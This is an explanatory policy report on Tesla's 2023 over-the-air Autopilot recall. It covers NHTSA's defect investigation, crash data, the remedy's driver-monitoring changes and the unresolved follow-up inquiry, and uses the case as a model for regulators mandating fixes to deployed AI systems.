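# Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall as a model for mandated fixes to deployed AI

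## How does a US vehicle recall work when the fault is in software?

In a US vehicle recall, the law requires the manufacturer to report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, notify owners, and provide a free fix, called the remedy. The car does not have to visit a workshop. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was an over-the-air update, which is software sent to the cars wirelessly. Four months later NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the update worked. The episode is relevant to the AI governance question of whether a government can make a developer correct an AI system that people are already using.

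Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages its speed and its distance from the car ahead. With both on, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person behind the wheel is still responsible for driving it. Engineers call this a Level 2 system, after a scale of driving automation from the standards body SAE International. Tesla also sells a more capable Level 2 product, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which works on city streets as well. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) on FSD's test version, Tesla wrote that drivers using any Level 2 feature must supervise it constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it.

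Since 2016, NHTSA's position has been that a driver's inattention can count as a fault in the car. This is not obvious if the driver is the one responsible.

### What counts as a safety defect

NHTSA's recall power comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The agency can seek a recall if a vehicle violates a specific federal safety standard or has a safety-related defect. The defect ground matters more for new technology because NHTSA can use it before a standard exists. NHTSA (2016) explained its reading of the law in an enforcement bulletin on automated driving.

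The Act defines a defect almost circularly, as "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material", so the courts have supplied the working test, mostly in 1970s cases against General Motors. A vehicle is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, where "significant" means only more than trivial and normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. NHTSA does not have to explain the engineering cause, because a bad performance record is enough. If the cause of a software hazard is known, NHTSA holds that a defect exists even if no failure has yet occurred on the road.

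The defect must also pose an unreasonable risk, so NHTSA asks whether the fault is likely to contribute to a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. The threshold is even lower for a grave hazard. In a case about carburetors that could cause engine fires, a federal appeals court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries unreasonable.

In a guidance bulletin, NHTSA treats software, and later updates to it, as motor vehicle equipment, so a fault in code can require a recall just as a cracked wheel can. NHTSA also warned that an automated system may be unreasonably dangerous if it lets drivers give up control but does not adequately allow for the distracted driver who must take it back. The bulletin lacks the force of law, so a manufacturer could dispute this interpretation in court. The underlying doctrine of foreseeable misuse is case law, however,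 and would be harder to change.

### The report, the letter and the remedy

Sections 30118 to 30120 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code contain most of a manufacturer's duties. Section 30118, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, requires a company to notify the government and the owners once it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect relates to safety. An NHTSA regulation, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), gives the company five working days after that decision to report to the government.

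NHTSA does not accept that a company can delay the five-day deadline by putting off its decision that a defect exists, although the wording would allow this if read literally. In a letter to Tesla about Autopilot, NHTSA (2021) counted the five days from when the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect, citing a 1987 federal court decision.

The filing is called a Part 573 report, after the regulation that requires it. In it, the manufacturer identifies the affected vehicles, estimates what share of them have the defect, describes the defect and its risk, and sets out the remedy. The manufacturer must also give a chronology of the events that led to its decision, including warranty claims and field reports. NHTSA posts these reports online, and much of what outsiders know about Tesla's software recalls comes from them.

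The manufacturer must send owners a letter that clearly describes the defect and its risk, states when and how the free remedy will be available, and explains how to complain to the government if the remedy does not come. Under Section 30120 of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer may repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation. It then reports its progress to NHTSA every quarter for two years and annually for three more.

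Parts of section 30120 assume that owners take their cars to a repair shop. If the manufacturer does not repair a car adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the car or refund its price. Failure to repair the car within 60 days after the owner presents it counts as evidence of unreasonable delay. An over-the-air update doesn't require the owner to present the car, so it is hard to say when the 60 days would begin. NHTSA can also order a company to speed up a slow recall, but only if it finds that more parts suppliers or more repair shops would help. Both provisions therefore offer little leverage over a software recall, though neither prevents one.

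### What NHTSA can investigate and compel

Few recalls involve a formal investigation, let alone an order. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the agency oversaw 966 recalls in 2019 and needed only 88 formal investigations, often because manufacturers agreed to a recall after informal discussions. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recalls* (2026) reports a similar number for 2025, with 982 recalls affecting more than 30 million vehicles.

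The Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) runs any formal investigation. It screens complaints from owners and data from manufacturers, and opens a preliminary evaluation if it suspects a trend. During the evaluation, it obtains records of crashes, complaints and warranty claims from the company and hears the company's side. If the matter needs closer study, ODI begins an engineering analysis, which can include inspections, tests and surveys. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis. According to NHTSA's owner booklet, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, if the investigators believe that a defect exists, a panel of experts from across the agency reviews the case, and if the panel agrees, ODI sends the manufacturer a recall request letter.

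A manufacturer can refuse NHTSA's request for a recall. To order one, the agency, using powers the statute gives the Secretary of Transportation, must first make an initial decision that a defect exists, publish notice of it, and let the manufacturer and any other interested person respond. If the agency then makes a final decision that a defect exists, the U.S. Code requires it to order the recall. The manufacturer can challenge the order in federal district court, where, according to NHTSA, the agency carries the burden of proof. The manufacturer doesn't have to provide a remedy while a court has the order on hold. A determined company could therefore delay a recall considerably, which probably helps explain why the agency prefers to negotiate.

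NHTSA's authority continues after the remedy goes out. If complaints or crashes suggest that a recall covered too few vehicles or that its fix does not work, ODI can open a recall query, which it aims to complete within eight months. It opened one into the Autopilot update in 2024. A query can lead to a wider recall or a different remedy. Under section 30120, NHTSA can also hold a hearing, on its own initiative or at the request of any interested person, on whether the manufacturer has reasonably met its duty to fix the defect. If NHTSA decides that it has not, the agency must order the company to take "specified action". NHTSA's listed enforcement actions include a consent order with the carmaker FCA US for failing to remedy defective vehicles adequately within a reasonable time.

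### The emergency-light update of 2021

All of these duties apply only if someone classes the change as a recall. Carmakers update their software constantly, and most updates are unrelated to defects. In autumn 2021, NHTSA and Tesla disagreed over which updates count as recalls.

In August 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. It covered 765,000 cars, almost everything Tesla had sold in the country since the 2014 model year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). In late September, during the investigation, Tesla sent some of its cars an update that helped Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and change the car's speed, but it did not file a recall.

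NHTSA wrote to Tesla's director of field quality on 12 October. It stated that any manufacturer that issues an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must file a recall notice with the agency. It asked whether Tesla intended to file one and, if not, what its technical or legal reasons were. NHTSA set a deadline of 1 November and said that failing to respond fully could lead to civil penalties of up to $22,992 a day, to a maximum of about $115 million.

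NHTSA also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash already under investigation, whether the new software would have changed the timing or the outcome. Tesla would come close to conceding that the old software had a dangerous gap if it answered yes, and would have to explain the purpose of the update if it answered no.

In its letter, NHTSA stated the general rule and asked Tesla to explain why it had not issued a recall, but did not find that the rule covered this update. Some press accounts overstated the letter. *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall* (Morris, 2021) reported that NHTSA had said the defect should have triggered a recall. Still, the agency clearly preferred a recall. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, took the letter as a clear sign of this, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over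 Lack of Recall*.

Tesla's reasoning may never have become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021), a memo in the investigation's file, records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire response, but does not identify which request Tesla was answering.

Within two weeks Tesla handled another software fault differently. On 23 October it released a new version to drivers testing FSD, and by the next morning they were reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), engineers halted the release, switched off the affected functions or restored older software, found the cause the same day, and began sending out a corrected version on 25 October. On 26 October the company decided to treat the fix as a recall. By 12 November all 11,728 affected cars had the new software. This case was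 easier than the one involving emergency lights, because a specific release had broken something that worked before and nobody could call the repair a mere improvement.

A recall in January 2022 removed a feature altogether. The test version of FSD had a "rolling stop" function, in use since October 2020, that let cars pass some stop signs without halting completely. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the company decided to disable it with a software update after two meetings with NHTSA.

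### FSD Beta and the word "recall"

The largest of these early software recalls came in February 2023 and covered all 362,758 US vehicles that had the test version, FSD Beta, or were due to receive it. According to the chronology in Tesla's report, NHTSA asked for a recall on 25 January, raising concerns that the cars could mishandle intersections when a yellow light was about to change, stop for the wrong length of time at stop signs, respond poorly to changes in the speed limit, and drive straight on from turn-only lanes. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February to a "voluntary recall", while "not concurring with the agency's analysis". It knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related and of no injuries or deaths.

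Accounts differ on how voluntary the recall was. Fortune (2023) wrote that regulators had "pressured" Tesla, and Carsales' *Tesla recalls 362,000 vehicles* (2023) said that NHTSA had ordered the recall. Tesla's filing records a request from NHTSA, but none of the formal steps that lead to an order. Still, NHTSA could have begun those steps, and its own tests, as Tom Krisher reported, had found an "unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety". The process also made Tesla state a conclusion that it disputed. Its template for the owner letter, *Important Safety Recall*, states that Tesla "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists".

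Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that calling an over-the-air update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong!" He has a point as far as ordinary language goes, because nobody calls the car back and many owners do nothing except let the software install.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* that an over-the-air update is a recall if it corrects an unreasonable risk, but not if it makes a reasonably safe system even safer. He rejects the view that such updates are not really recalls, because a danger is no less serious when the fix is easy. To mark the difference in convenience, he proposes the terms "physical recalls" and "virtual recalls", a distinction he has drawn since 2012.

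Smith accepts part of the complaint, calling the rule that owners must be mailed letters about repairs already made "a tad anachronistic". In its October 2021 recall, for example, Tesla planned to mail the letters on 28 December, more than six weeks after the last car had received the fix. Virtual recalls also have completion rates that can approach 100 percent, whereas millions of vehicles under ordinary recalls go unrepaired.

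Still, whether an update counts as a recall matters more than Musk's objection suggests. If it doesn't count, the manufacturer owes NHTSA no Part 573 report, chronology or progress reports, and the agency has no remedy whose adequacy it can later question. Smith's test doesn't remove the difficulty, because it depends on whether the system was reasonably safe before the update. Tesla and NHTSA could both have accepted his definition in 2021 and still disagreed about the emergency-light update. Smith expects such disputes to become more contentious as software controls more of the car.

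He also expects that, with virtual recalls, manufacturers will make decisions in seconds that once took weeks. A manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault may have to choose immediately whether to disable the feature, limit it, or leave it on until a fix is ready. It must then decide how much to test the fix before sending it to every car. In October 2021, Tesla's engineers tested a fix overnight.

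## What did investigators find, and what did Tesla agree to change?

ODI, NHTSA's defects office, opened its preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021, and Tesla filed the Autopilot recall 28 months later, on 12 December 2023. ODI first investigated cars that had hit parked emergency vehicles, then widened the investigation to how Autopilot affects drivers' attention.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes since January 2018 in which a Tesla struck a vehicle at a scene where first responders were working. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes with warnings such as flashing lights, flares and road cones. Every Tesla had Autopilot or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control on as it approached. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation planned to examine how well Autopilot detected obstacles, where it could operate,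 and how Tesla kept drivers engaged.

### Hands on the wheel

On 8 June 2022, ODI upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, covering an estimated 830,000 cars. It had dropped one of the original crashes, because the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on, and added six more, for a total of sixteen. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, where video existed, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. It also reports that no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact in the eleven crashes for which ODI had further data. Yet all eleven cars recorded the driver's hands on the wheel. Nine gave no attention warning until the last minute before the crash, and four of those gave none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use.

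The drivers had apparently complied with Tesla's monitoring, which mainly checked for hands on the steering wheel, but still had not reacted to the road. Tesla could have blamed them more easily if they had been tricking the monitoring.

Eleven crashes is a small sample, but ODI also closely examined 191 crashes of all kinds. It set aside 85 because of outside factors or insufficient data. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver failed to intervene or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main factor was using Autopilot in conditions that the owner's manual warns about, such as ordinary roads, rain or ice. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash. That figure is weaker evidence, since some drivers may have grabbed the wheel only when they saw the hazard.

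ODI also found that in the sixteen emergency-scene crashes, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact on average. *Elon Musk's regulatory woes mount* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that Musk had often argued Tesla was not at fault because its data showed Autopilot was off at the moment of collision. A record of whether Autopilot was on at impact would therefore miss much of its role in these crashes.

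### The 956 crashes

According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), ODI reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on at or shortly before impact. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, investigators closely examined onboard video, event data recorders and vehicle logs. The other 510, from the following year, were submitted under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving. For these, ODI relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. It drew similar conclusions from both sets.

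ODI set aside 489 crashes and sorted the other 467 into three groups.

| ODI's classification | Jan 2018–Aug 2022 | Aug 2022–Aug 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of traction | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Inadvertent steering override | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
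| Set aside: too little data to judge | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Set aside: FSD Beta in use | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| All crashes | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

The frontal collisions killed 14 people and, by NHTSA's count, injured 49. That is also the injury count for the 143 earlier collisions alone, so the true number was probably higher. These crashes were often severe because neither Autopilot nor the driver responded to the obstacle, and the car hit it at speed.

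For 109 of the 143 earlier frontal collisions, ODI could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than 500 feet in five seconds. The hazard was visible for less than two seconds in only eight cases, and NHTSA argued that a quick reaction could have made even those crashes less severe.

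ODI also checked what drivers did in 135 incidents. In 82 percent, they braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 percent, they steered that late or not at all. In a fatal crash in July 2023, for example, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, struck the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway. ODI inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

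This is strong evidence that the drivers were not paying attention, but it is weaker evidence that Autopilot was the reason. ODI reported no comparison group of crashes without Autopilot, and inattentive drivers also crash ordinary cars. The case against Autopilot's design rests more on NHTSA's finding that drivers crashed despite meeting Tesla's monitoring criteria, because the system was supposed to detect inattention whatever its cause.

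Steering overrides involved a different kind of error. Some drivers seem not to have realized that turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but left cruise control on, so the car kept its speed but no longer steered itself. In 43 of the 55 earlier cases, the crash came less than five seconds after the override. The traction crashes happened mostly on wet or other slippery roads, where Tesla advised against using Autopilot. The car typically left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip.

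### Tesla's crash rates and the missing data

Tesla argued that Autopilot made driving safer overall. It published this defense on X on 11 December 2023, the day before it filed the recall, in response to a Washington Post investigation. It later reposted the defense as *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024). For the last quarter of 2022, Tesla reported one crash for every 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.40 million miles without it. It put the US average at one crash per 652,000 miles. Given this record, Tesla argued, it would be "morally indefensible" not to offer the technology more widely.

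The comparison with the national average is misleading. According to NHTSA, Tesla's published rates typically count only crashes in which an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner, went off. Airbags deployed in 18 percent of police-reported crashes in 2021. If the national figure covers all police-reported crashes, the average for airbag crashes would be roughly one per 3.6 million miles. Autopilot would still do better, but by about a third rather than sevenfold. The comparison with Teslas not using Autopilot avoids this problem, but Tesla intended Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, and its figures do not adjust for this.

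Tesla also does not learn of some crashes, even severe ones. Its cars report a crash automatically only if they have a cellular connection and the antenna still works, and ODI found Autopilot crashes that the cars had never reported.

Tesla executives consider the federal reporting requirement unfair because they believe it makes Tesla's safety record look worse than it is, according to MPR News (2025). They have a point, since a manufacturer that learns of more crashes will report more, and most of the rivals that ODI questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes. NHTSA replied that this did not fully explain the difference between Tesla and its rivals, and that it had also examined how individual crashes happened and whether the driver could have avoided them, rather than simply comparing crash counts.

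Neither side's data therefore settles whether driving with Autopilot was more or less dangerous than driving without it. NHTSA could find a defect without answering that question, because the legal test required evidence of an unreasonable risk. A system that prevents many crashes can still pose such a risk if it causes others that a better design would avoid.

### Two descriptions of the defect

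NHTSA's case also depended on a comparison with other manufacturers. In late summer 2021, it had sent twelve of them questions about their Level 2 systems, and it later tested some of the cars. It concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" for combining a weak driver engagement system with "permissive operating capabilities". Autopilot was easy to turn on and did much of the driving, which made drivers more confident in it, but it did comparatively little to check that they were still supervising.

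Steering is the clearest example. Autopilot resisted manual steering adjustments and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. The other systems ODI tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centering automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving at all. It also criticized the name "Autopilot" for implying that the driver is not in control, whereas other companies used words such as "assist" or "team". NHTSA's public summary of the comparison gives no measurements and does not name the other systems, so outsiders cannot easily check how much Tesla's differed from them.

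NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, attributed foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes to a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

Tesla described the defect more narrowly in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), writing that in certain circumstances the prominence and scope of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It estimated that all 2,031,220 recalled cars had the defect, but gave no cause. It did not mention permissive automation, the comparison with other manufacturers, or concerns about the name Autopilot. It stressed that the driver is the operator of the vehicle and must keep both hands and attention on the driving task.

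Tesla took the same view of responsibility in its public defense. It discussed a fatal crash, then the subject of a lawsuit, in which a driver using Autopilot ran a stop sign. Tesla said that the driver was pressing the accelerator to hold 60 mph in a 45 mph zone, that the car had warned it would not brake, and that the driver accepted responsibility.

NHTSA nevertheless wrote that its analysis "aligns with" Tesla's conclusion. Both considered the controls on drivers inadequate. But a mismatch can be corrected either by monitoring drivers more closely or by restricting what the automation does and where. Tesla's wording suggested only closer monitoring, and its remedy mostly took that approach.

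### The five changes

Tesla delivered the remedy in software version 2023.44.30. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, the update went first to cars with a cabin camera and one of the two newest generations of Autopilot hardware, and other cars were to get theirs later. Owners could install it at their convenience. In a May 2024 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009*, NHTSA matched each of five changes to the failure it was meant to address.

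**Single-pull activation** was meant to reduce mode confusion, where a driver is mistaken about which automated functions are on. A new setting let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of a stalk instead of two. With it on, an accidental steering override turns off cruise control as well as Autosteer, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is more likely to realize that Autosteer is off. This directly addresses the 111 override crashes. But the setting was off by default on cars already on the road, and owners had to find it in a menu.

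**Stricter checks near traffic controls** required drivers using Autopilot off the highway to pay more attention when approaching traffic lights and stop signs.

**Closer monitoring just after activation** was meant for drivers who stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot came on. Tesla left this change out of the list in its release notes to owners, which the website Tessie reproduces in *Version 2023.44.30.3*.

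**Suspensions** of about a week apply to drivers who repeatedly stop supervising Autopilot. If a driver ignores several warnings, Autopilot switches off for the rest of the trip, and three or five of these forced shutdowns lead to a suspension, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera. The limit is five in the release notes for the first cars to get the update, which all had cameras. Drivers who turn Autopilot off themselves face no penalty, according to Tessie's *Version 2023.44.30.2*.

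**Larger alerts** were meant to fix warnings that drivers could easily miss. Tesla enlarged the text and moved it higher on the central screen, closer to the driver's line of sight, but only in the Model 3 and Model Y.

### What the update left alone

After the update, drivers could still use Autopilot outside the roads it was intended for, though with stricter checks at some points. NHTSA had identified this problem as "Autopilot can be engaged off-highway". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla recalls nearly all vehicles sold in U.S. to fix system* (2023) may have led some readers to think the update fixed it. The article reported that the update would limit where Autosteer could operate, but the passage it quoted was from Tesla's description of how the feature already worked.

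Before the recall, The Washington Post had already identified at least eight serious crashes between 2016 and 2023 on roads where Autopilot could not reliably operate, according to Business Recorder's *Tesla says it is 'morally obligated' to continue improving Autopilot*. Tesla claimed in its reply to the Post that Autopilot, used properly, had safety benefits "on all road classes". A day later, its recall report described basic Autosteer as designed for controlled-access highways.

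None of the five changes improved Autopilot's ability to detect obstacles, although the investigation had begun with cars that failed to stop for them. The remedy changed only software, so it could not add a cabin camera to older cars without one. It also included nothing specific to the 145 traction crashes, the second-largest group. Tesla did release an update to reduce hydroplaning crashes and another for high-speed collisions in turn lanes, but kept both outside the recall. NHTSA had raised the underlying problems with Tesla before the recall, and in its May letter it asked why the company had left them out and whether it would file a recall for them. NHTSA had asked similar questions about the emergency-light update in 2021.

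### How far NHTSA mandated the fix

NHTSA negotiated the remedy with Tesla and never ordered the recall. It did use compulsory powers to get information. The investigation's file index (NHTSA, 2024) includes a special order on driver monitoring that the agency's lawyers sent to Tesla in July 2023.

According to Tesla's recall report, the company and the agency met several times between 16 October and 4 December 2023. They discussed the agency's tentative conclusions about driver misuse, its expectation of a "voluntary recall", and the software changes Tesla proposed in response. On 5 December, Tesla decided to recall the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". By 7 December, five days before it filed the report, Tesla was installing the new software in cars on the production line, so it had evidently built much of the remedy during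 the talks.

Tesla acted "voluntarily" only in the sense that it acted before NHTSA began the formal steps toward an order. A copy of the agency's database entry in Justia's *TESLA MODEL S 2013* (2023) lists ODI, not Tesla, as the recall's initiator. This is uncommon, as NHTSA (2024) counted only 31 of 894 vehicle recalls in 2023 as influenced by the agency.

However, Tesla had considerable influence over the remedy because it proposed the changes, and NHTSA had reason to accept less than it might have wanted rather than fight over an order. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency had apparently decided this was the most it could get without another year of wrangling.

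Ann Carlson, then NHTSA's acting head, declined to judge whether the update would be enough, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Capable of Regulating High-Tech Vehicles, Carlson Says*. She said that the manufacturer was responsible for removing the risk, and that the agency had sometimes required a second recall when a remedy fell short.

In the recall report, Tesla's only stated reason for its decision was to resolve the investigation. In its May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked for a detailed account of the decision and copies of all related documents. Tesla sent its first response on 1 July and claimed confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). By then, ODI had closed the engineering analysis and opened its recall query into whether the remedy worked.

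## Did the update fix the problem?

Nearly every recalled car now has the update, but it is still unclear whether the update prevents crashes. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 1,821,966 cars, or 90 percent, by its first progress report on 1 May 2024. The total rose to 1,917,593 in the July 2024 report and, by the report of 28 January 2026, to 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent. Tesla listed none of the remaining 23,728 cars as scrapped, stolen or exported. That is hard to believe of a group that includes cars from 2012, so the share of surviving cars with the update is probably higher.

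These figures measure only installation. A car with the new software counts as remedied even if its owner has never turned on single-pull activation, the setting meant to prevent crashes after accidental steering overrides.

### Why NHTSA opened a second inquiry

When NHTSA opened its recall query, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024, it already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. Nine were frontal collisions with something in the Tesla's path, six involved a loss of traction, and five followed an accidental steering override. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists no injuries or deaths among them. The 20 crashes alone do not show that the update failed, because no update could prevent every crash, but they included all three types that had led to the recall.

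NHTSA was also concerned about the remedy's design. Its vehicle test center compared the old and new software and found no difference in when the car began to warn the driver if the cabin camera was covered. This suggests that any improvement in timing depended on the camera, which drivers can cover and some older cars lack. The result was preliminary and covered only the timing of warnings, so the update may have had other effects.

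Drivers could also undo part of the remedy. Single-pull activation was optional, and NHTSA's testers could switch it on or off while driving.

After releasing the remedy, Tesla also changed the sensitivity and timing of the closer monitoring that follows activation, though NHTSA did not specify whether this made the checks stricter or looser. A manufacturer can revise a software remedy at any time after installation, unlike a replacement brake part, so a high completion rate doesn't guarantee that the cars still have the remedy Tesla first released. NHTSA's last concern was that Tesla had issued related updates outside the recall.

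### What NHTSA asked Tesla to show

On 6 May 2024, NHTSA sent Tesla 17 numbered requests for information. The most important one for judging the remedy was for mileage data. For each week after 12 December 2023, NHTSA asked for the miles driven with Autopilot on and the remedy installed, with Autopilot on but no remedy, and without Autopilot. It also asked for monthly mileage back to January 2021. Tesla had to break all of this down by model, model year and Autopilot hardware.

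For each of the five changes, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had calculated a "predicted effectiveness percentage", meaning the share of relevant crashes it expected the change to prevent, and, if so, how. It also asked how Tesla had tested each change, including whether it had used human participants. Unless Tesla had estimated the benefits before release, it would have to admit that it had sent a safety remedy to two million cars without an estimate of how well it would work.

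NHTSA also asked for data on how drivers responded, including weekly counts of warnings and suspensions and the number of cars with single-pull activation turned on. For every crash after the recall, it asked whether the car had the remedy and how long before impact the last warning came. Crashes without a recent warning would probably mean the new monitoring was missing drivers' inattention, while crashes soon after a warning would probably mean the alerts came too late or were too easy to ignore.

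Tesla faced penalties of up to $27,168 a day, capped at about $136 million, if it did not answer fully. The original deadline was 1 July, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) extended it to 28 August for the questions about the five changes, so that Tesla could meet the requirements of a new upload portal. The memo did not extend the deadline for the mileage question, so NHTSA has probably had that data since mid-2024. The public has not seen it because Tesla claimed confidentiality for its first response.

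### Comparing crashes before and after

The crash counts seem to show a large improvement. ODI classified 216 crashes from roughly the year to August 2023 into the three types, compared with 20 in updated cars between the recall and the opening of the query. The second period lasted only 135 days, so the table below also scales its count up to a full year.

| Crash type | Year to August 2023 | Updated cars, 12 December 2023 to 25 April 2024 | Same pace over a year | Apparent fall |
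|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 68 | 9 | 24 | 64% |
| Loss of traction | 92 | 6 | 16 | 82% |
| Steering override | 56 | 5 | 14 | 76% |
| All three | 216 | 20 | 54 | 75% |

Much of this apparent 75 percent fall could come from how crashes were counted in the two periods. The 216 crashes came from all Teslas with Autopilot, but the 20 came only from cars that already had the update, which Tesla released in stages. If the updated share of the fleet rose steadily from zero to 90 percent over the 135 days, an average of 45 percent of cars would have had the update. A fully updated fleet would then have had about 120 crashes a year instead of 54, and the apparent fall would be 44 percent. The actual figure depends on how quickly owners installed the update in the first weeks.

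Late reports could account for the rest. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had identified numerous crash reports filed several months or more after the crash. NHTSA understood that some of Tesla's data sources had failed to identify incidents as intended, and that the company was going back through older data. In one case, Tesla did not report a fatal crash involving FSD on 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024. Assuming steady installation, 16 more crashes from the 135 days would erase the apparent fall. NHTSA called its count of 20 preliminary.

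The number of miles driven with Autopilot is also unknown. If drivers disliked the extra warnings and used Autopilot less, crashes would fall even if each mile was as dangerous as before. The same would happen if they switched to FSD, which NHTSA excluded from the query. But if Tesla's fleet and its use of Autopilot grew after 2023, the crash counts would understate any improvement.

The traction crashes are another reason for doubt. They fell the most, although none of the five changes specifically addressed them. The fall is poor evidence for the recall remedy because Tesla's separate update for hydroplaning may have helped, or the fall may reflect the problems with the counts.

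A fairer test would compare crashes per million Autopilot miles in updated and non-updated cars during the same weeks. The groups would still differ, because Tesla first sent the update to cars with a cabin camera and newer hardware. NHTSA requested mileage by model and hardware, which would let it compare similar cars, but only for a short time. Over-the-air recalls are attractive because they are fast, but that speed also quickly shrinks the comparison group, and by 1 May 2024 just 10 percent of the fleet still lacked the update. Tesla was releasing the update in stages anyway, so it could have kept the comparison fair by choosing at random which cars got it first.

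### What outside experts thought

Critics doubted the remedy before there was any crash data on it. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University engineering professor who had worked for NHTSA, called it "a good initial step" in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management in December 2023. She wanted Tesla to block Autopilot in places it was not designed for, such as city streets, and suggested offering it only to drivers with good scores on Tesla's internal monitoring. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety welcomed the added warnings but thought the remedy did not fix Autopilot's repeated failures to detect emergency workers and similar hazards. William Wallace of Consumer Reports thought the recall should have come at least five years earlier and that NHTSA needed more practical power to force recalls.

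After NHTSA published its letter in May 2024, the criticism became sharper. In *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*, Krisher (2024) quoted Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon saying Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". Koopman warned that other carmakers would start offering inadequate remedies if NHTSA did not respond forcefully. He was guessing at Tesla's motives, but he also doubted that Tesla had done much analysis to support the changes, which is easier to check because NHTSA had asked for that analysis.

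Cummings raised the more basic problem that no monitoring technology can force drivers to pay attention. She had found in her research that once a system takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do. Drivers can keep their eyes on the road and still "be a million miles away", she told Krisher. If she is right, even a well-designed version of Tesla's remedy could only partly work, and limiting where Autopilot operates would matter more. The earlier crashes somewhat support her view, since many of those drivers had their hands on the wheel and still didn't react.

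Tesla does not seem to have answered these criticisms publicly. The Associated Press asked the company for comment on NHTSA's letter. Carrier Management reported that Tesla had disbanded its media relations department and did not respond to questions about the recall.

### The query in late 2026

NHTSA appears never to have closed the query, though its eight-month target for doing so passed in December 2024. The most recent public document seems to be a second extension memo, dated 27 August 2024, which gave Tesla until 4 September to upload attachments about the updates it had issued outside the recall. The agency has therefore not said publicly whether the remedy was adequate, nearly three years after Tesla released it.

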